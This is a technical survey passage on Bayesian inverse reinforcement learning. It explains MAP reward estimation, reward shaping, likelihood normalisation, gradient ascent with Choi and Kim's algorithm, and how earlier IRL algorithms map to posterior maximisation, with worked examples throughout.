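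Rescaling the reward does cause a loss if the learner's own policy is meant to be noisy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by $1/\beta$. If the expert's true coefficient is $\beta_E$ but the learner assumes $\beta$, the expert's reward appears to be $\beta_E/\beta$ times its true size, so the learner gives the bonus the wrong relative weight. The upper limit on the resulting loss is proportional to $(\beta_E/\beta - 1)^2$, which makes it 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error. More demonstrations don't remove this loss, but it doesn't arise for a learner that takes the best action under the rescaled reward.

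Ramachandran and Amir overlook the trade-off in a remark about their sampling algorithm. They prove that it is fast for $N$ states if the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They say this is hardly a restriction, because the learner can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the policy. But shrinking the range beforehand can change the policy unless β grows to match. With 100 states, reducing the maximum from 1 to 0.01 while keeping β at 2 is equivalent to keeping the maximum at 1 and reducing β to 0.02, which treats the expert as almost random. Raising β to 200 would restore the original posterior, but the proof would no longer guarantee fast sampling, because its bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the product of β, $N$ and the maximum reward.

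### Demonstrations without errors

The maximum likelihood estimate has a finite size only if the demonstrations include some apparent mistakes. If the expert picks $a$ in all four choices, the probability of the data is $(1+e^{-\beta d})^{-4}$. This is 0.973 when $\beta d = 5$ and 0.9998 when $\beta d = 10$, and it keeps rising towards 1, so no finite reward maximises it. In a larger problem, scaling up any reward that makes all the demonstrated actions strictly best also brings the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1, so the data don't favour one of their directions over another.

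The prior then determines where the search ends. A uniform prior on a box stops it at the edge, which is why the MAP reward for the cleaning robot's dock was 1 after a single switch. A Gaussian prior stops it at a point that depends on β. Villin and colleagues exclude error-free experts from their guarantees because the expert's randomness makes the reward identifiable. They note that a large β can approximate such an expert, but the guarantees weaken as β grows.

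*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what perfect and noisy experts reveal about the reward. A perfect expert's policy shows only which actions are best. The policy of a Boltzmann expert with a known β also shows how much better they are, which fixes the scale of the reward. Two ambiguities remain, because the policy doesn't change under potential shaping or when an action's reward is divided differently among its possible outcomes with the same expected reward.

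### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a path, the potential $\Phi$ of each state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's value from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount. Within each state, the Q values of all actions also shift by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change.

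For example, give the cleaning robot's hall a potential of 2 and its dock a potential of 0, with γ = 0.5:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original $Q^*$ | Shaped $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Hall, switch | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dock, switch | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot's best policy under the shaped reward is still to go to the dock and stay there, even though the reward seems to discourage going to the dock and encourage leaving it. The robot loses 2 when it enters the dock and gains only 1 extra, worth 0.5 after discounting, if it leaves on the next step.

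Shaping each reward with its own potential $\Phi$ does not change the mean-optimal policy, because the added term is linear in $\Phi$. If the learner replaces $R_1$ and $R_2$, which have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, with versions shaped by $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, the new mean is the old mean shaped by $p\Phi_1 + (1-p)\Phi_2$.

The likelihood is the same for all shaped versions of a reward, so the MAP estimate is the version with the highest prior density. With independent standard normal priors on the four rewards in the table, the shaped reward has $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of the original's prior density. Replacing one with the other in a list of candidates could therefore make a different candidate the MAP reward and change which behaviour the estimate favours.

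Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the same potential in every state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that even this change matters to a cautious planner that judges each option by its worst case. Suppose two equally likely candidate reward functions give actions $a$ and $b$ rewards of (4, 2) and (1, 2). Action $a$ has the higher mean reward, but $b$ has the better worst case. Subtracting 10 from both rewards in the first candidate gives (−6, −8). Action $a$ still has the higher mean, but now it also has the better worst case. A cautious planner therefore needs a reference point that makes the candidates comparable.

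A constant added to the reward at each step can also matter when the agent controls how long a task lasts, because a bonus for every step would reward a traveller for delaying arrival indefinitely. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, notes that such constants are harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, which usually rules out most shaping. For noisy experts of the kind that Villin and colleagues study, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition is that only constant potentials produce a shaping term that doesn't depend on the action. The robot meets it. Its two actions lead to different places, so the shaping term is the same for both only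 if the hall and the dock have equal potentials.

Shaping terms generally stop cancelling when the discount factor changes. With a discount factor below 1/3, the shaped reward in the table favours leaving the dock, although the original reward still favours staying. With a potential of 100 in the hall, the two rewards disagree at any discount factor below 0.495, close to the original 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that after any change in the discount factor, however small, some reward that fits the expert perfectly can be as wrong as possible, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

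A change in the transition probabilities causes the same problem, but demonstrations in a second environment can also resolve ambiguities about the reward that remain after the first. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to watch the expert. It tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one it expects to provide the most new information about the reward. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

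### The missing normaliser in the 2007 likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir absorb $Z$, the sum in the Boltzmann denominator, into the posterior's overall constant. They argue that the constant doesn't matter because sampling needs only the ratio of two densities. That is true of $P(D)$, but $Z$ depends on the reward and doesn't cancel from the ratio. Taken literally, their posterior under a uniform prior is

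$$P(R\mid D) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big).$$

Raising a state's reward never lowers $Q^*$, so this density is highest when every state has the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$. Each $Q^*$ then equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value possible. The MAP reward would be $R_{\max}$ in every state whatever the expert did, and every policy would be optimal for it.

The Choi and Kim version of the likelihood keeps the sum. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$ shows why this solves the problem:

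$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{1}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,[Q^*(s,a';R)-Q^*(s,a;R)]\big)}.$$

The likelihood depends only on differences in value between actions, so a constant reward explains the expert's choices less well than a reward that makes those choices better than the alternatives.

Leaving out the sum can also mislead a learner that uses the posterior mean. Return to the robot whose hall is worth 0 and whose dock has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior and β = 2. The estimates of the dock's reward after one observation are:

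| Observed in the hall | MAP, with the sum | Mean, with the sum | MAP, without it | Mean, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot switches to the dock | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Robot stays in the hall | −1 | −0.16 | 1 | 0.18 |

Without the sum, seeing the robot avoid the dock counts as evidence that the dock has a high reward. A high dock reward raises the value of staying in the hall for one step, because the robot could go to the dock afterwards. It raises the value of switching even more, but the formula without the sum omits that value.

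The proof that sampling is fast uses the likelihood formula without the sum. The same argument works for the correct likelihood, because when the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the differences between Q values shrink too.

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) studies the same omission in robots that learn from whole movements, where the denominator is an integral over every movement the person could have made. Hoegerman and Losey prove that a learner can ignore the denominator if it is the same for all candidate rewards. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, this requires the feature totals of the possible movements to form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice.

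In their example, a robot learns whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The "horizontal" reward gives every angle a score of −5 or less, while the "vertical" reward ranges only from about −1.6 to 0. If the person demonstrates a perfectly horizontal cup and β is 1, the correct posterior probability of the horizontal reward is 95%. Without the denominator it is 3%, because the vertical reward gives every angle a higher score.

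Hoegerman and Losey also simulated 100 people in each of three tasks, with three demonstrations per person, and measured how far the robot's mean estimate was from the true reward weights. Ignoring the denominator gave the largest error in every task. The most accurate method generated an artificial demonstration for each reward it considered, so that the denominators cancelled. When the list of actions is short, a program can calculate the denominator by adding up its terms.

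## Finding the MAP reward by gradient ascent

Choi and Kim search for the MAP reward by gradient ascent. Their algorithm starts with some reward function, computes the gradient of the log posterior, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the reward through $Q^*$, so computing the gradient requires the derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to the reward.

### How optimal values change with the reward

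$V^*$ is the highest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each policy. For the cleaning robot, with a reward of $h$ in the hall and $d$ at the dock,

$$V^*(\text{hall}) = \max(h+d,\; 2h).$$

The first expression is the value of going to the dock and staying there, and the second is the value of staying in the hall. The graph is two flat sheets that meet in a crease at $h=d$.

A function of this kind is convex, which means that its value at a mixture of two rewards is never above the same mixture of its values at each. Choi and Kim prove this by taking a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the mixture $tR_1+(1-t)R_2$:

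$$V^*(tR_1+(1-t)R_2) = tV^\pi(R_1)+(1-t)V^\pi(R_2) \le tV^*(R_1)+(1-t)V^*(R_2).$$

The inequality holds because $\pi$ can't do better than the best policy for $R_1$ or for $R_2$. The same argument works for $Q^*$.

Each flat piece of the graph covers one reward optimality region. Inside the region of $\pi$, the optimal policy doesn't change, so the gradients are constant. The 2015 paper gives them as

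$$\nabla V^* = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}E^\pi, \qquad \nabla Q^* = (I-\gamma T E^\pi)^{-1}.$$

The entries of these matrices are discounted visit counts. The row of $\nabla Q^*$ for the pair $(s,a)$ lists how often the agent will use each state-action pair if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. For instance, raising the dock's reward by 0.1 raises $V^*(\text{hall})$ by 0.1 when $d>h$, but has no effect when $d<h$, because the best policy then never visits the dock from the hall.

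The graph has a crease at the boundary between two regions, so it has no single gradient there. The formula still gives a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at that point without rising above it. The boundaries have no volume, so a randomly chosen reward almost never lies on one. But the zero reward lies on the boundary of every region, so a small random reward is a safer starting point, even when zero is the prior mean.

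### The gradient of the log posterior

For one observed action $a$ in state $s$, the log likelihood is $\beta Q^*(s,a)$ minus the logarithm of the Boltzmann denominator. Differentiating that logarithm gives an average of the gradients of all the actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities $\pi_\beta(a'\mid s)$. With an independent Gaussian prior of mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on each reward, the whole gradient is

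$$\nabla \log P(R\mid D) = \beta\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big[\nabla Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_\beta(a'\mid s)\,\nabla Q^*(s,a')\Big]-\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term raises the rewards that the agent would collect after the observed action. The second subtracts the same quantity averaged over all the available actions, so together the two terms don't change a reward that the agent would collect equally often whatever it did. They nearly cancel once the model gives the observed action a probability close to 1. The last term pulls each reward towards its prior mean. Suresh and Doshi (2021) derive the same terms in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, but print $2\sigma^2$ in the last denominator, which would halve this pull.

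The visit counts in $\nabla Q^*$ assume optimal behaviour after the first action, even though the expert is noisy, because the Boltzmann likelihood itself makes this assumption. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a family of route models in which a traveller chooses noisily for $H$ steps and then follows the best route. Setting $H=1$ gives the likelihood used in Bayesian IRL.

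If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the chain rule converts the gradient with respect to the rewards into a gradient with respect to the weights, and the visit counts become discounted feature totals.

Choi and Kim write their update rule with the gradient of the posterior instead of the log posterior. The two gradients point in the same direction, but their sizes differ enormously. If the model gives each of 500 observed actions a probability of one half, the likelihood is about $3\times10^{-151}$. A step proportional to it would leave the reward effectively unchanged, so a practical program has to use the logarithm.

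### A worked step

Suppose there is one state with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the expert picks $a$ three times and $b$ once. Both rewards have a standard normal prior, and $\beta$ is 1. Future reward is the same after either action, so it cancels, and the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Start with both rewards at 0, which gives each action a probability of 0.5. Each choice of $a$ contributes $1-0.5$ to the gradient for $r_a$, and the choice of $b$ contributes $-0.5$, for a total of 1. The prior term is zero. With a step size of 0.5, $r_a$ rises to 0.5 and, by symmetry, $r_b$ falls to −0.5. The next steps are:

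| Steps taken | $r_a$ | $r_b$ | P(expert picks $a$) | Pull of data on $r_a$ | Pull of prior on $r_a$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.731 | 0.076 | −0.500 | −0.424 |
| 2 | 0.288 | −0.288 | 0.640 | 0.440 | −0.288 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.364 | −0.364 | 0.674 | 0.303 | −0.364 | −0.061 |
| Limit | 0.342 | −0.342 | 0.665 | 0.342 | −0.342 | 0 |

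The first step overshoots the MAP reward, and later steps approach the point where the gradients of the log-likelihood and log-prior cancel. The rewards end up 0.68 apart, compared with 1.10 under the maximum likelihood estimate, so the prior reduces the difference by more than a third.

### Reusing solved policies

In a larger problem, most of the work in each step goes into finding an optimal policy and inverting a matrix. Both results stay valid for as long as the reward remains in the same region, so Choi and Kim's Algorithm 1 stores them:

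1. Pick a starting reward, find its optimal policy $\pi$, and compute the matrix $H^\pi$, the part in brackets in the region's inequalities. Store $\pi$ and $H^\pi$.
2. Compute the gradient and take a step to a new reward $R_{\text{new}}$.
3. If $H^\pi R_{\text{new}}\le 0$, the new reward is still in the region of $\pi$, so keep the policy.
4. If not, run the same test with every stored matrix, and reuse the policy of any that passes.
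5. If none passes, solve the MDP for $R_{\text{new}}$ and store the new policy and matrix.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

For the cleaning robot, suppose $h$ and $d$ have standard normal priors, $\beta$ is 2, and the learner has seen ten switches from the hall to the dock. The search starts at $h=0.5$, $d=0$, where the best policy is to stay in the hall. The gradient is (−6.72, 6.22), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (−0.17, 0.62). That point fails the test $h\ge d$ for the stored policy, so the program plans again and finds that going to the dock is now best. The next step leads to (−0.47, 0.87), which passes the test for the new policy, so the program doesn't need to plan a third time.

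Choi and Kim report that storing these results made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast on a grid of 24 by 24 cells. The test also requires storing $H^\pi$, which has 2,304 rows and columns for 576 states and 4 actions, or about 5.3 million entries. If the reward depends on only 36 feature weights, the program can multiply $H^\pi$ by the feature matrix once and store about 83,000 numbers instead.

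The program can reuse $\nabla Q^*$ within a region, but it must recompute the Boltzmann probabilities and the prior term at every step. Suresh and Doshi's published algorithm instead stores the gradient of the posterior. In the table above, $a$ is the better action after both the first and second steps, but the total gradient changes sign between them. A program that reused the earlier gradient would move away from the peak.

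### Local maxima

Gradient ascent stops at any point from which every small step leads down. That point is sure to be the MAP reward only if the log posterior is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. (Choi and Kim write "convex", which is the condition for finding a minimum.) The log likelihood of an observation is

$$\beta Q^*(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big).$$

Both terms are convex in the reward, and the difference between two convex functions can have many local maxima. The convexity of $Q^*$ therefore provides usable gradients but doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find the global maximum.

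Within a single region, $Q^*$ is linear and the log likelihood is therefore concave. With a Gaussian prior, each region can contain at most one peak, so the danger is that the search ends in the wrong region.

The earlier example of an unseen choice shows how this happens. An expert can stop and collect a reward of 1, or go right to a junction and choose between $x$ and $y$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the learner sees the expert go right ten times but never sees what it does next. The priors for $x$ and $y$ are normal with variance 1 and means 0.5 and 0. Going right is worth $\max(x,y)$, so either a high $x$ or a high $y$ would explain the data. The posterior has one peak at $x=2.43$, $y=0$ and another at $x=0.5$, $y=2.24$. The first is 2.8 times as high, but a search that starts with $y$ above $x$ climbs the second. If the learner draws its starting point from the prior, the search climbs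 the lower peak about 36% of the time.

Choi and Kim reply, with support from experiments but no proof, that local maxima are good enough in practice because they generally lie in the reward optimality region of the policy that fits the data. This reply is strongest when the learner has seen the expert act in every state, since only one deterministic policy then fits the data. When some states are missing, several regions fit, and a peak in one of them isn't necessarily the right one. In the junction example, going right is the best first move at both peaks, so both fit everything the learner saw, but the best action at the junction differs between them.

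With little data, even the observed actions may be suboptimal under the reward at a local maximum. If the only observation is a single move to the right, the higher peak is at $x=1$, $y=0$, where going right and stopping are equally good. The lower peak is at $x=0.5$, $y=0.60$, where stopping is better than going right.

A common remedy is to run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the highest posterior density. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) does this and also replaces the maximum in $Q^*$ with a smooth approximation, which removes the creases but not the extra peaks. In the junction example, five random starts would all miss the higher peak only 0.6% of the time. In a larger problem with ten separate junctions of this kind, a single start would reach the highest peak only about 1% of the time.

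The MAP reward can also lie exactly on a crease. If the priors for $x$ and $y$ both have a mean of 1 and the expert stops once, the peak is at $x=y=0.78$. The likelihood gradient lowers whichever of the two is larger, and the prior gradient raises both. The gradient never reaches zero near this peak, so the steps have to shrink, because a search with fixed steps would keep jumping across the crease.

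### Versions with a single peak

Some models avoid this problem, including the maximum-entropy model, which makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the loss for this model is convex whenever the total reward is linear in the reward's parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The observed path contributes a linear term to the log likelihood, whereas the Boltzmann model has the convex term $\beta Q^*$ in its place.

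The quadratic program that Qiao and Beling use for a fully observed, optimal expert also has a single peak, because the search stays within one known region. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) extends this program to action-dependent rewards and a two-player game. A related quadratic program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds slack variables, which allow the expert's actions to be suboptimal, with a penalty.

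Qiao and Beling's second model allows incomplete and noisy observations. It replaces the plain Gaussian prior with a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of similar states are correlated. The probability that the expert prefers one action to another rises smoothly with the difference between their Q values. This problem is convex too, because the model calculates those Q values with the observed policy held fixed, which makes them linear in the reward. As a result, they are the optimal Q values only for rewards under which the observed policy is optimal.

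After finding the most probable rewards for the observed states, the program uses a posterior mean to predict the rewards for the other states. In one test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley, and the program received the expert's actions in 60 of 120 states. A car trained on the predicted reward escaped about as quickly as one trained on the true reward.

### Optimising some rewards and interpolating the rest

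Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a similar combination for rewards that aren't weighted sums of features. Their program picks a limited set of points in feature space, usually the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. It searches for the most probable rewards $u$ at those points, along with settings that control how relevant each feature is. All other rewards follow from

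$$r = K_{r,u}^{\top}K_{u,u}^{-1}u,$$

where the $K$ matrices hold the covariances between states. Suppose there is one chosen point with a reward of 1, and the covariance between two states at distance $x$ is $e^{-x^2/2}$. A state at distance 1 then gets a reward of 0.61, and one at distance 3 gets 0.01.

This formula gives the mean of the Gaussian process given $u$. A Gaussian distribution's mean is also its peak, so the interpolated rewards are the most probable ones given $u$. The method finds $u$ by searching for a peak too, so it doesn't do the kind of averaging that Ramachandran and Amir recommend. It also discards the uncertainty about the interpolated rewards. At distance 1 in the example, the standard deviation is 0.80, which is larger than the predicted reward.

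The objective generally isn't concave when the program learns the feature settings, so Levine and colleagues use random restarts. The prior density can also grow without limit as two of the chosen points become perfectly correlated, which would lead the search to a useless solution in which all rewards shrink to zero. This problem is specific to maximising a density, and they address it by adding a further prior that penalises such correlations. In their tests on a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects, 16 or more demonstrations were enough to learn rewards whose policies were as good as those for the true reward.

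### Estimating the expert's beliefs as well

An expert may act on a mistaken idea of how the world works. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses MAP estimation to infer the reward and the expert's internal model of the transitions together. The gradient has the same form as Choi and Kim's, the gradient of the observed action's value minus the average gradient across actions, but adds a second part for the transition model. That part raises the estimated value of the expert's actions by giving more probability to valuable next states.

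We can't tell from the data alone, for example, whether an expert walks towards a door because it values what is behind the door or because it wrongly believes that the door leads somewhere else. Wei and colleagues therefore use a prior that favours models which predict the observed transitions well, with a weight $\lambda$ that represents how accurate they think the expert's beliefs are.

One experiment compared three values of $\lambda$ on a 5 by 5 grid, where the expert walked to the top right corner. With $\lambda=0.001$, the inferred model allowed diagonal moves towards the goal, which were impossible in the real grid, and the learned reward gave the goal only 21% of the total weight. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 10, the goal's share was 43% and 41%, and impossible moves were rarer. A method that fitted the transitions first and the reward afterwards gave the goal 36%.

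A large $\lambda$ also makes the learner cautious. It keeps the model accurate where there are data, while the rest of the objective lowers the value of the learner's policy under the model. The model therefore becomes pessimistic about situations the data don't cover. In simulated robot control with ten expert demonstrations, the two versions of the method beat the other algorithms in six of nine settings. But training the fuller version was unstable, and its performance alternated between nearly optimal and mediocre.

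Estimating the reward and transition model jointly weakens the case for averaging, because planning with the mean of each doesn't generally maximise expected value. The MAP estimate at least pairs a reward with beliefs that make it a good explanation of the behaviour, although it leaves out every other plausible pair.

*Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (2012) had already used MAP estimation to learn about an environment from an expert's actions. In that setting, the expert can't see the full state, and changes in its beliefs make gradients hard to compute. The method uses a gradient-free local search, which again may miss the posterior's global maximum.

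### Recent uses of the method

Suresh and Doshi adapted the gradient search to robots whose view of the expert is partly blocked or unreliable. Their program adds up the probabilities of all the actions the robot may have missed, then looks for the reward that maximises the total. It therefore averages over the hidden actions and maximises only over the reward. They tested it on a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person.

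*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) applies Choi and Kim's method to computer break-ins. Shinde and Doshi convert system logs into a sequence of the attacker's actions and infer weights for six features, such as evasion, impact and the length of the attack. The ranking of these weights may help investigators recognise the same group when it changes its tools. Because the attacker's true preferences are unknown, Shinde and Doshi check whether a second IRL method gives similar results. Agreement is useful evidence, but a MAP estimate alone can't show how strongly the data favour one ranking over another.

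Gradients can also help approximate the whole posterior. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) use variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simpler distribution until it resembles the posterior. This distribution can supply a mean reward for planning or a range of rewards for a cautious policy, so a designer can avoid random sampling without settling for the MAP estimate.

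## Earlier algorithms read as MAP estimation

Choi and Kim's remaining argument for the MAP reward is that some earlier IRL algorithms can be read as finding it. Most of the earlier algorithms weren't Bayesian. Each scored reward functions with a formula and returned the one with the best score. Choi and Kim rewrite five of these scores as posterior densities, so the reward with the best score is the MAP reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir had already stated a similar result for one algorithm.

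### From a score to a posterior

A typical score has two parts. The fit $f(D;R)$ measures how well the reward function $R$ explains the demonstrations $D$, and the penalty $g(R)$ expresses a preference for some rewards over others, such as small ones. The algorithm maximises $f - \lambda g$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MAP estimation maximises $\log P(D\mid R) + \log P(R)$, which is also a sum of two parts, so we can match them:

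$$P(D\mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta f(D;R)\big), \qquad P(R) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\lambda\, g(R)\big).$$

The logarithm of the product is $\beta(f-\lambda g)$ plus a constant. Because $\beta$ is positive, the reward that maximizes this also maximizes $f-\lambda g$, so the MAP reward is the one the algorithm returns. Here $\beta$ only scales the fit and doesn't have to describe how reliably an expert acts.

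The form of the penalty determines the prior. A penalty on the sum of the squared rewards corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a penalty on the sum of their absolute values corresponds to a Laplacian prior. A hard limit on the size of the rewards corresponds to a uniform prior within that limit.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

The algorithm in Ramachandran and Amir's result comes from Ng and Russell and applies when the learner knows the expert's whole policy $\pi$. Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that it considers only rewards under which $\pi$ is optimal, and chooses between them with two rules of thumb. It prefers a large gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, and it prefers small rewards, most of them zero. The quantity to maximise is

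$$\sum_s \Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a\ne\pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)\Big] - \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|.$$

Doubling every reward doubles this quantity, so it can grow without limit. The usual remedy, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is to cap each reward at some $R_{\max}$.

Ramachandran and Amir state in their Theorem 2, without printing a proof, that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, this algorithm returns the MAP reward for their model with a Laplacian prior. The prior matches the algorithm's penalty term, but the likelihood doesn't match its gap term.

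The cleaning robot shows the difference. Its hall has reward $h$, its dock has reward $d$, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert goes to the dock and stays there. The gap is $0.5(d-h)$ in both places, so the total is $d-h$. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, β is 2, and the prior density of each reward is proportional to $e^{-|r|/2}$. The matching penalty is $\lambda = 1/4$. If the learner sees one action in each state, the estimates are:

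| What the learner maximises | Hall | Dock |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear program | −1 | 1 |
| Posterior with the normalised Boltzmann likelihood | any $h \le 0$ | any $d \ge 0$, with $d-h = 1.10$ |
| Posterior with the likelihood as printed in 2007 | 1 | 1 |

The constant reward in the last row is a result of the missing normaliser discussed earlier.

When the normaliser is included, the log likelihood flattens out as the gap grows. The linear program's objective instead grows linearly with the gap, which pushes the rewards to their limits. The two objectives nearly agree when β times the gap is small and there are only two actions, but an expert with a small β acts almost at random, whereas the theorem assumes an optimal expert.

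The theorem becomes correct if the likelihood is proportional to the exponential of β times the total gap, and zero for rewards under which $\pi$ isn't optimal. Choi and Kim explicitly replace Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert with this score, which is chosen to fit the algorithm.

### Choi and Kim's theorem

In Theorem 1, Choi and Kim state that five algorithms are equivalent to MAP estimation with a likelihood proportional to $\exp(\beta f)$. In the table, $\hat V_E(R)$ is the average discounted reward along the demonstrations, $V^*(R)$ is the value of the best policy from the same starting states, and $\hat V_{E,i}$ is the demonstrations' average discounted total of feature $i$.

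| Algorithm | Fit function $f(D;R)$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | $\hat V_E(R) - V^*(R)$ | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss function | $-\big(V^*(R) - \hat V_E(R)\big)^q$, with $q$ = 1 or 2 | Gaussian |
| MWAL | $\min_i \big[V_i^{\pi^*(R)} - \hat V_{E,i}\big]$ | Uniform |
| Policy matching | $-\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s)\big(J(s,a;R)-\hat\pi_E(s,a)\big)^2$ | Uniform |
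| Maximum entropy | $\log P_{\text{MaxEnt}}(D\mid R)$ | Uniform |

The second row has a corrected sign. Both of their papers print this fit as $(\hat V_E - V^*)^q$, which is right for $q=1$. For $q=2$ the square is positive, so maximising it would favour rewards that make the expert look as bad as possible. For example, if the robot goes to the dock, a reward of $t$ for the hall and $-t$ for the dock makes the expert's behaviour fall short of the best policy by $2t$. The printed score is then $4t^2$ minus a penalty of $\lambda t^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases if $\lambda$ is below 4.

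Choi and Kim prove the theorem in the appendix to their 2015 paper with a short lemma for each row. In each lemma, they write down what the algorithm maximises, take the logarithm of the proposed posterior, and show that the two expressions have the same maximum. The algebra is simple, so the result depends mainly on whether the starting expression describes the algorithm accurately.

### Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories

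When the learner has only recordings of the expert, it doesn't know what the expert would do in every state. Ng and Russell's algorithm for this case writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and builds up a list of rival policies. As The Gradient describes it, the learner starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the expert's from sampled runs. A linear program then picks the weights that make the expert's value exceed the rivals' by as much as possible. The learner finds the best policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the list and repeats.

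The lemma replaces this procedure with a single problem, maximising $\hat V_E(R) - V^*(R)$. A uniform prior adds only a constant, so the MAP reward maximises the same difference. But the new problem compares the expert with the best policy for $R$, which may be the expert's own. If the values are exact, the difference never exceeds zero, and it equals zero for every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

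For a robot that starts in the hall and goes to the dock, the fit is zero when $d \ge h$ and $d-h$ otherwise. With a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, half of the possible rewards tie for the highest posterior density, including a reward of 0 everywhere.

The original algorithm avoids most of this ambiguity because it searches for a reward that distinguishes the expert from other policies. If the list contains the policy of staying in the hall, the linear program maximises $(h+d)-2h = d-h$. With the same limits on the rewards, the only solution is $h=-1$ and $d=1$. This solution is one of the MAP rewards, but the posterior does not favour it over the others.

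A finite recording can also distort the estimate, because Choi and Kim define $\hat V_E$ as a sum over the recorded steps, while $V^*$ includes reward over an infinite horizon. Suppose the recording of the robot has three steps, the first in the hall and the next two at the dock. Then $\hat V_E = h+0.75d$, and the fit is $-0.25d$ when $d \ge h$. The fit is largest over the square at $h=d=-1$. The estimate is therefore a constant negative reward regardless of the robot's goal, because the recording omits penalties that the best policy would still incur.

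The omitted part can be large. In their 2011 gridworld tests, the recordings lasted 50 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so 60% of the total discounted weight fell after each recording ended. Their MAP variants in those tests used other fit functions. A learner that needs this fit function can calculate both values over the same number of steps.

### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) designed a method for mobile robots that choose routes across open ground. They wanted to learn the cost of each kind of terrain from example paths, because a designer can easily draw a good path but has trouble choosing the costs that produce it. In one test, they drew two kinds of path over the same area, one that kept to the road and one that stayed out of sight. The program learned different costs from each and planned matching routes in a part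 of the map it hadn't trained on.

The method requires the example path to beat every alternative by a margin, and the margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the example. A loss function defines this difference, for instance by counting the places the planner visits that the teacher didn't. Violations are allowed at a price. For one example, the algorithm minimises

$$\Big(\max_\pi\big[V^\pi(R)+L(\pi)\big]-\hat V_E(R)\Big)^q+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|R\|^2,$$

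where $L(\pi)$ is the total loss of policy $\pi$.

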